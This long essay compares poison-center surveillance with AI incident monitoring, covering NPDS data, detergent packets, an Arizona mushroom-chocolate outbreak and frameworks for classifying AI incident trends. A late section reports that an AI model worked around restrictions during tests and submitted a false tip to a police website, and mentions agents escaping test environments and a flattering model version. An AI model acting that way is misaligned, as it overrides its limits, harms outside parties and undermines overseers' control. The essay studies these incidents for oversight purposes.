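*Overall calls to poison centers are declining, but serious cases are increasing* (Medical Xpress, 2024) describes a University of Virginia study of the 15 years to 2021. The study covered 33.7 million exposures (ScienceBlog, *Severe Poisoning Cases on the Rise*). Unintentional exposures fell by 0.8% over the period, but those that caused severe harm rose by 37.4% and fatal ones by 65.3%. Among adults, deaths from intentional exposures rose by 233.9%.

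Either a change in people's habits or a change in the harm could produce this pattern. In the invented example below, a center records the same numbers in both cases.

| | First year | Later year, if only habits change | Later year, if only harm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minor poisonings | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Share reported to the center | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| **Minor cases recorded** | **540** | **360** | **360** |
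| Actual serious poisonings | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Share reported to the center | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| **Serious cases recorded** | **50** | **70** | **70** |

If parents now turn to search engines or chatbots instead of calling, that would explain the fall in minor cases but not the rise in serious ones. The rise might come from hospitals consulting poison centers about patients they used to treat alone, or from medical examiners sending in more lists of overdose deaths. America's Poison Centers (2025) reported 1,300 more serious outcomes in 2023 than in 2022, an increase of under 1%, and over 15,000 more cases from health care facilities, an increase of about 3%. Since cases from these facilities grew faster than serious outcomes, at least some of the growth in hospital calls probably comes from changing habits.

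Medical practice can also change what the centers record. Between 2019 and 2024, they logged 965 cases in which a machine did the work of a patient's heart or lungs, and the yearly number rose by 54%. America's Poison Centers attributes the increase partly to doctors' growing awareness of the treatment.

There is also good evidence that harm has increased. The National Safety Council's figures, which don't depend on calls to poison centers, show 60% more poisoning deaths in 2024 than ten years earlier. Public Health Post's *Spikes in Severe Unintentional Pediatric Poisoning* reports that the rate of serious outcomes from unintentional exposures among children rose noticeably after 2015, while the rate of mild ones stayed fairly stable. The severe cases often involved substances such as methadone, marijuana edibles and the opioid treatment buprenorphine. If more homes contain these products,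 more children will get hold of them, even if each packet is no more dangerous than before.

Both explanations are therefore probably right, and NPDS alone can't show how much each contributes. NPDS and national death counts can even move in opposite directions. National poisoning deaths fell sharply in 2024, but America's Poison Centers described poisonings that year as becoming more severe. The centers may be right about the cases reported to them, which include few of the opioid deaths that dominate the national total.

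### When a count doubles and the risk falls

AI incident counts have the same problem in a worse form, because the use of AI is growing much faster than the use of bleach. Suppose a database tracks people harmed by a chatbot's advice about medicines:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about medicines | 10 million | 40 million |
| People harmed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of harms that reach the database | 10% | 10% |
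| Incidents recorded | 50 | 100 |
| People harmed per million conversations | 50 | 25 |

The number of incidents has doubled, although the risk per conversation has halved. A hospital has twice as many patients to treat, but someone deciding whether to ask the chatbot a question should care more about the risk per conversation. If a famous lawsuit had also raised the share of harms reaching the database to 20%, the database would have recorded 200 incidents in the second year, four times as many as in the first.

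For example, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that companies reported 537 driverless car crashes to the US road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5.

The 2025 mileage is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, averaging two figures for Waymo's share of the industry (49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports). Using only one of these shares would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate fell in either case.

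### Comparing AIID with official collision reports

In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues tested whether AIID could reveal how a risk is developing without such official data. They borrowed an idea from epidemic control. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not count infections accurately, but they could often tell whether the disease was spreading, stable or in decline, and act on that. The researchers defined six phases for a type of AI incident:

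| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and uncommon for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
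| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The suggested response depends on the phase and ranges from only watching to mandatory reporting and audits.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report every collision within ten days and disclose how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in AIID, which come mainly from the press. AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

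The monthly numbers had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. News coverage can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, which was not statistically significant.

Software then assigned each month a phase, based on how its count compared with the average for that series and whether counts had been rising. The two sources produced the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The kappa was 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because AIID had no incidents in 46 months and the state's record never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

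Abraham and colleagues give the shared period as January 2019 to February 2025 and count it as 85 months, but that span has only 74. An 85-month period ending in February 2025 would have begun in February 2018, so it is unclear which months the results cover.

AIID also includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, while many of the state's reports concern minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The weak correlation therefore partly reflects these differences in scope, as well as poor press coverage of self-driving cars. Still, anyone who used AIID to follow collisions in California would have been misled.

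In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company suspended its service. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID recorded slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the extra news coverage.

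Two of their other results need caution, starting with the phases. They state that a month counted as "endemic, unmitigated" if it was at least 0.3 standard deviations above average, but their published totals match a threshold of 0.5. The choice of threshold changes the phase of 26 of the 128 months in AIID's full self-driving series, because a month with a single incident falls between the two thresholds.

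AIID incidents per million miles declined between December 2020 and November 2024, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate were constant, a change at least that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The researchers nonetheless take the decline as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. Their calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

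### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of people who know the technology should assign phases, using incident reports as one source among several, and that software should not assign them by itself. The press has already presented one such judgment as a research finding. In early 2026 a post on AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

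To show what a panel could do, the researchers read AIID's self-driving reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. Software also detected shifts in the state's collision record, and those closest to Cruise's arrival and withdrawal came in December 2021 and August 2023.

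The people who did this demonstration already knew the industry's history, so it doesn't show how well an independent panel would perform. They also assumed that no company would make its cars more dangerous, which let them treat changes in the number of incidents as changes in mileage. But one purpose of surveillance is to detect when a product has become more dangerous. A better test would give experts the AIID reports for an industry whose official figures they had never seen and compare their phases with those figures.

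There are no official figures on the use of deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered videos, images and voices. To estimate use, Abraham and colleagues counted the "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure publicity. After they adjusted AIID's 296 deepfake incidents for use and publicity, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022 and stay high for the remaining 43 months of data. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023.

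Changing the settings moved the jump to as early as September 2021 but did not remove it. The phase is less certain because it came from the researchers' judgment rather than the data. Under the six-phase rules, the period after the jump is "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated", perhaps sensibly, because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced the risk.

The stars are the weakest part of the analysis. They measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many deepfakes people make or how many victims see one. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether deepfakes had become less risky or the number of stars had simply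 grown faster than the number of incidents.

They also report that the risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after. AIID was then recording about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so one incident more or less could have produced the result.

### A framework that starts with a question

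Mengesha and colleagues begin by having the analyst specify exactly what to count, using a monitoring question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. One of their examples covers conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these, per calendar year, a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

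The analyst then estimates both the harm and the amount of use in two consecutive periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are inadequate, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum estimate of the harm.

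The direction of the two trends gives one of four results:

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use is rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Use is falling** | Concentrating: protect those still affected | Receding: continue the present approach |

A question is unclassifiable if the evidence can't establish both directions. Simulations show how much the uncertainty in the estimates matters, so the result is a set of probabilities.

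For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. They classified the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%. AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, which alone would have suggested that the danger was growing quickly.

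Most of the evidence for the improvement came from OpenAI. The company had estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published its own grades of how different models responded. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to every major chatbot. But OpenAI had graded responses to deliberately challenging conversations, so the true share of bad responses may have been much lower than 60%. The researchers also assumed that this share stayed constant from January 2024 to July 2025, although OpenAI released and withdrew an excessively flattering version of its model during that time. The estimated fall comes entirely from the last five months of 2025.

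Better estimates would require data that companies and public bodies rarely publish:

| Harm | Usage data needed | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Miles driven, by company, place and month | Official mileage for California tests; industry estimates for the whole country |
| Bad responses to suicidal users | Relevant conversations, by model version, country and age group | Some percentages from OpenAI; none from Google as of May 2026 |
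| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | Police searches and the arrests that followed | Partial federal figures; no national inventory of state and local searches |
| Deepfake investment fraud | All attempts, including failures | Complaints from people who lost money |

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the last two. Most fraud victims don't report the crime, and fraudsters don't report their failed attempts. About 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints. Many of those who do complain may not know that the voice or video was fake.

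The framework's main advantage is that a constant reporting bias doesn't distort its trends. If a database always records one harm in ten, its trend will be right even though its total is far too low. AI incident reporting is rarely that constant, because a single lawsuit can attract dozens more and editors sometimes add years of old incidents at once. Analysts should check whether reporting has changed before they trust a trend. The classification also leaves out the size of the harm. In the chatbot example, a "mitigating" trend accompanied an estimated 1.6 million more bad responses.

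### Poisonings that nobody recognized

An accurate denominator doesn't help if the people harmed are never counted in the numerator. Between 1994 and 2011, South Korean companies sold about 41 disinfectants for household humidifiers. People added them to the water tank to kill germs, and the humidifier sprayed the chemicals into the room. Park, Gassert and colleagues explain in *Lessons From the Household Humidifier Disinfectant Tragedy (HHDT)* that the law required no toxicity tests for these products. Some of the chemicals were already approved for disinfecting carpets, and companies could sell them for humidifiers without a new assessment.

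The disinfectants injured people's lungs, but the authorities detected nothing for about 17 years. Investigators later traced 41 cases to 2006, 51 to 2009, 108 to 2010 and 182 to 2011, but nobody had those numbers at the time. Doctors at a private hospital in Seoul were the first to suspect a link, and the national disease control agency confirmed it in November 2011 through patient studies and animal experiments. By February 2024, an official committee had attributed 5,667 of 7,901 reported cases to the disinfectants, including 1,847 deaths. The total kept growing long after sales ended, partly because officials recognized more diseases, such as asthma in 2017.

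Unlike someone who has swallowed bleach, these patients did not know what to tell a doctor. They had trouble breathing, which has many possible causes, and had been using a product meant to keep their homes healthy. Their families had little reason to mention the humidifier, and a doctor who saw one such patient had little reason to ask about it.

South Korea had no national poison center, and Park and colleagues argue that it needs one, with a shared database of cases and rapid alerts. A center might have shortened the disaster by connecting doctors at different hospitals once any of them suspected a chemical, and it could have gathered information on what the products contained. But a telephone service would probably not have been the first to link the illness to a poison, because callers must already suspect one. The hospital in Seoul had the advantage of seeing several patients with the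 same unusual illness.

### A registry of patients examined by toxicologists

The Toxicology Investigators Consortium (ToxIC) collects cases from doctors who specialize in poisoning. According to the American College of Medical Toxicology's *About ToxIC*, the college set up its main registry because accurate data on the harmful effects of drugs and chemicals were lacking. A medical toxicologist formally evaluates every patient in that registry and notes how each substance relates to the illness. The toxicologist can use the patient's history, an examination, hospital records and laboratory tests. Most evaluations happen in person, though some are done by video or from the patient's chart alone.

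The registry received 8,868 cases from 67 hospitals in 2024, according to its annual report by Culbreth and others. In 501 of them, an organ not working properly was one reason for calling the toxicologist. These patients most closely resemble the Koreans with damaged lungs, since the doctor may start with the illness and work back to a substance. The registry also added "perceived dietary, wellness, or lifestyle benefits" as a reason for exposure in 2024. That would describe the man who ate sodium bromide better than the NPDS code for intentional misuse does.

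A related ToxIC project tests patients' blood, so it doesn't depend on what they think they took. Between 2020 and 2024, it enrolled 2,261 people with suspected opioid overdoses and tested samples left over from their hospital care. The project produced the first published description of the clinical effects of medetomidine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into street drugs.

ToxIC is only a partial remedy because a doctor usually has to suspect a poison before calling a toxicologist. Only 181 of the patients registered in 2024 were outpatients, though someone being slowly poisoned may see a family doctor for months before going to hospital. Toxicologists gave environmental evaluation as a reason for the encounter in 79 cases and occupational evaluation in 15, together less than 1% of all reasons. The registry has no denominator either, and five new sites joined in 2024, so its totals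 can rise without any increase in poisoning.

### Biased decisions and dependence on chatbots

Someone rejected by a biased hiring program is in some ways in a worse position than the Korean patients, who at least knew they were ill. Suppose a program accepts 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another. About 100 people in the second group have lost a place because of the bias, but even an expert who interviewed all 800 who were rejected could not tell which 100 would otherwise have succeeded.

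An audit can detect this bias by comparing the groups. The employer's records contain every application and decision, so the auditor has the denominator as well as the numerator. If the records don't show which group each applicant belongs to, the auditor can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name or an address. Both methods need access to the system, which a company may refuse unless the law requires it.

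Reports can still help an auditor decide where to look. A person wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match knows about the arrest and may learn what caused it. Mengesha and colleagues cite ten such cases that the American Civil Liberties Union documented in the United States through 2024. The cases prove that the error happens, but measuring how often would require police records. At the other extreme, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces it before anyone identifies the problem. Waiting for reports would not reveal harms like that.

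Gradual dependence on a chatbot is closer to the humidifier case. A person may spend more time with the chatbot every month, see friends less and find the chatbot comforting throughout. Relatives or a therapist may notice first. Their reports could describe the problem and suggest questions for research, as the doctors' suspicions did in Seoul, but they couldn't show how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. People may use chatbots more because they were already lonely.

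Surveys can measure AI use. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. In another survey, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions. Neither figure measures how many users became dependent or were harmed.

That would take a cohort study. Researchers would measure participants' loneliness, sleep and contact with friends before some of them began using a chatbot heavily, and repeat the measurements every few months. With participants' consent, they could get usage data from the service's logs instead of relying on memory. People who choose to use a chatbot heavily may still differ from those who don't, so researchers could also run a smaller experiment in which they ask randomly chosen users to stop for a month and compare them with those who continue.

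Cohort studies are slow and need many people. If 2% of heavy users and 1% of light users became dependent in a year, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some dropped out. The chatbot would probably change several times during the study, so they would also need to record which version each person used.

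## From a detected hazard to a warning or recall

A poison center can warn the public, advise doctors and alert health departments, but it cannot order anyone to stop selling a product. A company, regulator or legislature has to change or withdraw it. Three US cases from 2012, 2024 and 2025 are documented well enough to distinguish what the centers' data contributed from what other evidence contributed.

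### Laundry detergent packets

Two poison centers, in Charlotte, North Carolina, and Philadelphia, raised the alarm about laundry detergent pods, or packets. In early May 2012, the Charlotte center learned of two critically ill toddlers and the Philadelphia center learned of a third. The packets had been on the US market since 2010, but several manufacturers had started selling them only in 2012.

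The centers' national association, then called the AAPCC, warned the public on 17 May. In *Why should you be concerned about concentrated laundry detergent packets?* (2012), it described the three children and told parents to lock the packets away. It also quoted the Charlotte center's medical director, who said nobody was certain what in the product was making children sick.

On the same day, the association created a product code for the packets, which let analysts separate them from other detergents. *Health Hazards Associated with Laundry Detergent Pods* (Beuhler, Henretig and colleagues, 2012) compared the next month's cases. Among children aged five or younger, 55% of those exposed to packets vomited and 7% became drowsy, compared with 34% and 2% of those exposed to other laundry detergents. The number of packet exposures alone could have simply reflected the product's popularity, but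 these differences suggested that packets were more harmful.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers left out children whom the centers had not followed. Most of those children probably had mild symptoms or none, so the percentages are likely too high for both groups. Parents may also have been quicker to call about an unfamiliar product.

On 25 May, when poison centers had received nearly 250 reports, Procter & Gamble said it would put a double latch on its tubs of Tide Pods, according to Associated Press' *P&G to add latches to make detergent packs safer* (2012). CDC's *National Chemical and Radiological Surveillance Program* says the agency's joint investigation with the poison centers contributed to that decision. But the company announced the latch more than three weeks before the month of data was complete, so the first cases, the warning and the publicity probably mattered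 more than the comparison.

Two children under the age of two died in 2013 after swallowing laundry detergent packets. That year, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked manufacturers to act voluntarily. ASTM International, a standards organization, published a voluntary safety standard in October 2015. It covers packaging and warning labels and calls for a bitter substance in the film and a minimum burst strength, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP). Nearly all products on sale complied by December 2016, more than four years after the first warning.

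Tark (2019), in *Liquid Laundry Packets Post-Implementation Period Report Through 2018*, estimated the change in emergency department visits by children under six:

| | July 2012–June 2013 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 4,300 | 4,200 | 3,500 |
| Packets sold | 2.05 billion | 4.71 billion | 4.92 billion |
| Visits per million packets | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Visits per million children | 178 | 175 | 148 |

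A packet sold in 2018 was much less likely to send a child to hospital, and this decline was statistically significant. But Americans were buying more than twice as many packets, so the decline per child was smaller and not statistically significant. Injuries also became less severe, and the share of these young patients admitted or transferred by hospitals fell from 11% to 4%. The standard may not account for all of the improvement, since parents may have become more careful as the product grew familiar.

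The visits in this table came from a national sample of hospitals and the sales from a market research company, so NPDS could not have produced it. Poison centers found the hazard and measured its early growth, but they lacked the sales data needed as a denominator to judge the remedy.

Injury rates later fell, but exposures remained frequent. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which the rate of packet injuries among young children peaked in 2015 and declined through 2022. The industry's trade association says that unintentional exposures among children under six recorded in NPDS fell by 12% between 2012 and 2024. The packets had their own code for only part of 2012, so if the association started from that partial year, the real decline was larger. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Liquid Laundry Detergent Packet Exposure Burden among Young Children* (2024) reports 36,279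 calls in the last three years of its data, or one every 44 minutes. The hospital's researchers want every container to meet the federal rules for child-resistant packaging, because the voluntary standard lets manufacturers choose among six methods.

In April 2024, by contrast, Procter & Gamble recalled 8.2 million bags of packets because the bags could split open near the zipper. CPSC's *Procter & Gamble Recalls 8.2 Million Defective Bags* (2024) lists no confirmed injury from the defect. The company could identify the defect by comparing a split bag with its design. The 2012 packets had worked as their makers intended, so only a record of injuries could reveal the problem.

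### Diamond Shruumz

On 1 June 2024, two young adults in Yavapai County, Arizona, shared a Diamond Shruumz chocolate bar, advertised as containing mushroom extracts for "microdosing", and both had seizures. The next day, two teenage girls in the same county ate the brand's chocolate, and both needed breathing tubes. *Severe Health Outcomes Linked to Consumption of Mushroom-Based Psychoactive Microdosing Products*, by Walker, Roland and colleagues, describes how Arizona's two poison centers connected the four cases. The table combines the paper's dates with outbreak counts from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigation of Illnesses* (2024).

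| Date in 2024 | Action | Illnesses reported nationally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Poison centers alert the state health department and warn the public | Four in Arizona |
| 7 June | FDA advises people not to eat, sell or serve the products | Not given |
| 12 June | CDC alerts doctors and health departments | 12 by 10 June |
| 18 June | FDA discusses a voluntary recall with the company | 26 by 17 June |
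| 27 June | The company recalls every flavor | 48 by 1 July |
| 16 July | FDA warns that some shops are still selling the products | 69 by 15 July |
| 31 October | CDC gives its final count | 180 |

Half of the patients with a known date had fallen ill by 8 June, according to *Severe Illness Associated with Eating Mushroom-Containing Chocolate Products* (Rumph, Winquist and colleagues, 2026). Much of the later growth in these counts came from investigators finding older cases, which makes the outbreak look as if it grew fastest after the recall. One Arizona patient had received treatment two months before the investigation began, but nobody saw a pattern until four similar patients appeared in two days.

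Poison centers first linked the illness to the brand. CDC then searched NPDS and found severe cases in other states, some in people who had eaten the company's gummies and cones. State health departments used a standard questionnaire to collect details that NPDS lacked from patients, relatives, doctors and medical records.

Patients who reported eating more tended to be sicker. None of the 15 who had eaten up to six pieces of a bar needed a breathing tube, compared with 4 of the 14 who had eaten seven to ten pieces and 14 of the 27 who had eaten more. The company's website suggested two pieces as a starting dose and gave no maximum. The link between amount and severity strengthens the case against the bars, but it can't show how often a bar made someone sick, because everyone in the comparison was already at least moderately ill.

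Laboratory tests produced a third kind of evidence. FDA tested 54 samples and found the mushroom chemical muscimol in some, the prescription drug pregabalin in others, and a synthetic hallucinogen in more than half. Two bars of the same flavor could contain different substances. No single substance explained all the symptoms. CDC (2024) still listed the cause as unknown after the recall, so regulators had acted on evidence about the product without waiting to identify the ingredient responsible.

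Walker and colleagues attribute all 180 cases to Diamond Shruumz, but only 118 patients had reportedly eaten that brand. Another 36 had eaten mushroom chocolate of an unknown brand, and 26 had eaten a different brand. FDA and CDC listed three possible deaths in 2024, while Rumph and colleagues report two. The recall did not cover the other brands, but in December 2024 FDA announced that companies may not use the muscimol-containing mushroom *Amanita muscaria* as an ingredient in ordinary food.

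### Acetaminophen

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), saying it would increase their babies' risk of autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the controversy, concludes that the announcement contradicted major medical organizations and misrepresented the best evidence. The Washington Examiner reported that within hours, some pregnant women posted videos of themselves taking the drug in protest. Viewers might reasonably have worried about overdoses.

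A month later America's Poison Centers, the poison centers' association, published figures on that narrower question. *U.S. Poison Centers Report No National Increase in Acetaminophen Exposures* (2025) states that cases in the first nine months of 2025 were comparable with those in the same period of 2024, and that fewer than 1% involved pregnant patients. The statement does not mention the briefing or the videos.

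The data stopped on 30 September, eight days after the briefing. Those days made up about 3% of the period, so even a 50% jump in exposures during them would have raised the nine-month total by only about 1.5%. If exposures among pregnant patients had doubled throughout the nine months, the total would have risen by less than 1%. The figures were good evidence against a large national increase during 2025 but weak evidence about the briefing's effect. Daily counts of pregnant patients through October would have been more useful for measuring that effect.

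Other data revealed a change that poison centers could not have seen, because nobody calls them when a patient is not given a painkiller. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026) describes a Lancet study that found emergency room orders of acetaminophen for pregnant patients fell by 10% in the months after the briefing. Orders for comparable women who were not pregnant did not change. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that prescriptions of leucovorin, a drug the briefing promoted as a possible autism treatment, rose sharply among children. Exposure cases also cannot settle whether acetaminophen affects autism. That question requires studies that follow mothers and children over years.

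### Who can act, and why a center without power matters

Authority over a dangerous product depends on the type of product. FDA regulates food and medicines. It can order a food recall if the danger is serious enough, but it must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. CPSC oversees household goods such as detergent packets, and federal law forbids selling a product under a recall that CPSC has ordered or negotiated. CDC can investigate and alert doctors but cannot recall anything. State health departments can investigate and warn, and some can remove products from shops.

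Legislatures can change the rules for a whole class of products. CDC says its study of 2,405 e-cigarette exposures reported to poison centers informed a federal law enacted in January 2016 that requires child-resistant packaging for liquid nicotine.

Because a poison center has no enforcement power, a hospital doctor can describe an unexplained seizure to it without starting a legal case against anyone. The center can also warn the public before it has the evidence a regulator would need. Arizona's centers issued their warning 24 days before the Diamond Shruumz recall and 16 days before the state health department's consumer alert. Parents and doctors can act on a center's warning at once, although it does not bind shops.

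### The 2025 cuts at CDC

CDC relies on a small group of specialists in its Division of Environmental Health Science and Practice to monitor NPDS and investigate outbreaks such as Diamond Shruumz. On 1 April 2025 the US health department began laying off about 2,400 CDC employees, including nearly everyone in that division. In June it called back more than 460, many of them in environmental health.

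Poison centers kept answering calls and uploading cases in the meantime, and the association has its own toxicologists to review anomalies. The states probably missed some federal notices. At the 2015–2016 rate of about five a month, ten weeks without any would mean about a dozen missed, though CDC does not appear to have published the actual number. An outbreak across many states would have been the greater danger, because a local center cannot write a national case definition or coordinate dozens of health departments.

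The division has resumed at least some of this work. Ten of the 17 people who wrote the April 2026 report on Diamond Shruumz list the division as their employer. This doesn't show that its daily monitoring is back to its former strength, because most of the investigation took place before the layoffs.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The actions occurred during tests and internal use. In most of the cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

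The police had marked Claude's false tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026).

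Arizona's poison centers went from the first patients to a public warning in about two days. The comparison with Philadelphia is not entirely fair, because four people having seizures are much easier to notice than one bad tip among many. But the roles were also divided differently. In Arizona, patients, doctors and poison centers could all observe the harm without the manufacturer's help. In Philadelphia, the police could see that the tip was worthless but probably not that an AI had sent it. Anthropic had the logs, judged the severity and decided what to publish.

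Faster detection would have required someone to check what the model was doing on outside websites. A simple case-based rule could have flagged every form a model submitted to a government site during a test. Recipients could also help if test traffic carried a label and a contact address. With those, the police could have asked about the tip the day it arrived.

Outsiders could still act on Anthropic's disclosure. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

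Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue, however, that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which would put it outside the Commission's powers. The Commission's position is therefore somewhat like FDA's, except that it learned of the hazard from the manufacturers and has no independent service collecting cases.

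### When a blog post became a study

AI incident databases have no power to restrict a product, but they can reach the public. The "study" of deepfake fraud in the Guardian's headline was a post on AIID's blog, based on incidents that editors had collected, many of them from newspapers. The Guardian's report therefore seemed to add independent evidence, although it rested partly on earlier press reports.

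The post may well have been right about the danger, but AIID's counts could not establish how common such fraud was. The 2012 detergent warning is a better model. It described three children, stated what the doctors did not know and gave instructions for parents. AIID could publish warnings in that form and state near the top, where a journalist would see it, what its counts can't measure.

### A response ladder for AI incidents

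An AI incident service needs rules for deciding how strongly to respond. The ladder below has five steps.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who can take it | When to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One credible report, or an unusual group of reports | An incident database, poison center or researcher | The report has an innocent explanation, or the evidence supports another step |
| Developer notice | A log, transcript or repeated test that identifies the system and the fault | Anyone who has the evidence | The developer has fixed the fault and an outsider has tested the repair |
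| Public warning | Several independent cases, or one severe and well-documented case, in which the danger may continue | A database, poison center, health department, regulator or developer | The danger has passed, or new evidence shows that the warning was wrong |
| Restriction | Evidence that ties serious harm to a particular feature, version or use | The developer or deployer, or a regulator with legal power over the system | Tests show that the feature is safe enough to restore |
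| Withdrawal | Evidence that serious harm is likely to continue and that a restriction would not prevent it | The developer or deployer, or a regulator or court with legal power | A replacement passes independent tests |

The service should skip steps when people are in immediate danger. Arizona's poison centers warned the public without waiting for the company to respond. A response also doesn't have to reach the most severe step. Anthropic went straight to a restriction, cutting off internet access for its evaluations, and did not have to withdraw the model.

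Juniper, the invented chatbot, told a heart patient to take a double dose of medicine. The first report included an exported log, so an incident service could notify the developer the same day. A second patient received the same advice after the supposed repair. The service should then warn users to ask a pharmacist about missed doses, and the developer should block such questions until it understands the fault. Withdrawing the whole chatbot would make sense only if the block failed or dangerous answers appeared on many other subjects.

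A notice to a developer should set a deadline. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a software flaw before publishing it, because early publication could help attackers. That is far too long for bad medical advice, which endangers users whether or not the problem is made public. If a fault could seriously injure someone, one day to reply and a few days to contain the problem would be more reasonable.

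A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw a model faster than a manufacturer can recall a chocolate bar. It can replace the model for every user, as OpenAI did with its excessively flattering update, whereas recalled bars can remain on smoke shop shelves. A recall is nearly useless for a model that people have already downloaded, and the strongest measure available may be a warning to users and the websites that host it.

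### False alarms and delay

How much evidence a step needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *B* the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that acting would cause if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

***p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)**

Suppose a correct public warning would prevent 19 serious injuries and a mistaken one would do as much harm as a single injury. The service should then warn if the chance that the hazard is real is more than 1 / (19 + 1), or 5%. Suppose withdrawing the system would also prevent 19 injuries, but a mistaken withdrawal would do as much harm as 19 injuries because many patients rely on the system. The threshold for withdrawal is then 50%. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but the calculation shows why the same evidence can justify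 a warning without justifying a withdrawal.

The acetaminophen briefing shows how a warning based on weak evidence can do harm. If pregnant women left a fever untreated because of it, they took on the risks of the fever without any established benefit to their babies. The speaker's authority increased the potential harm, since a similar statement from one poison center would have reached far fewer patients. A government should therefore require stronger evidence than a poison center does before issuing the same warning.

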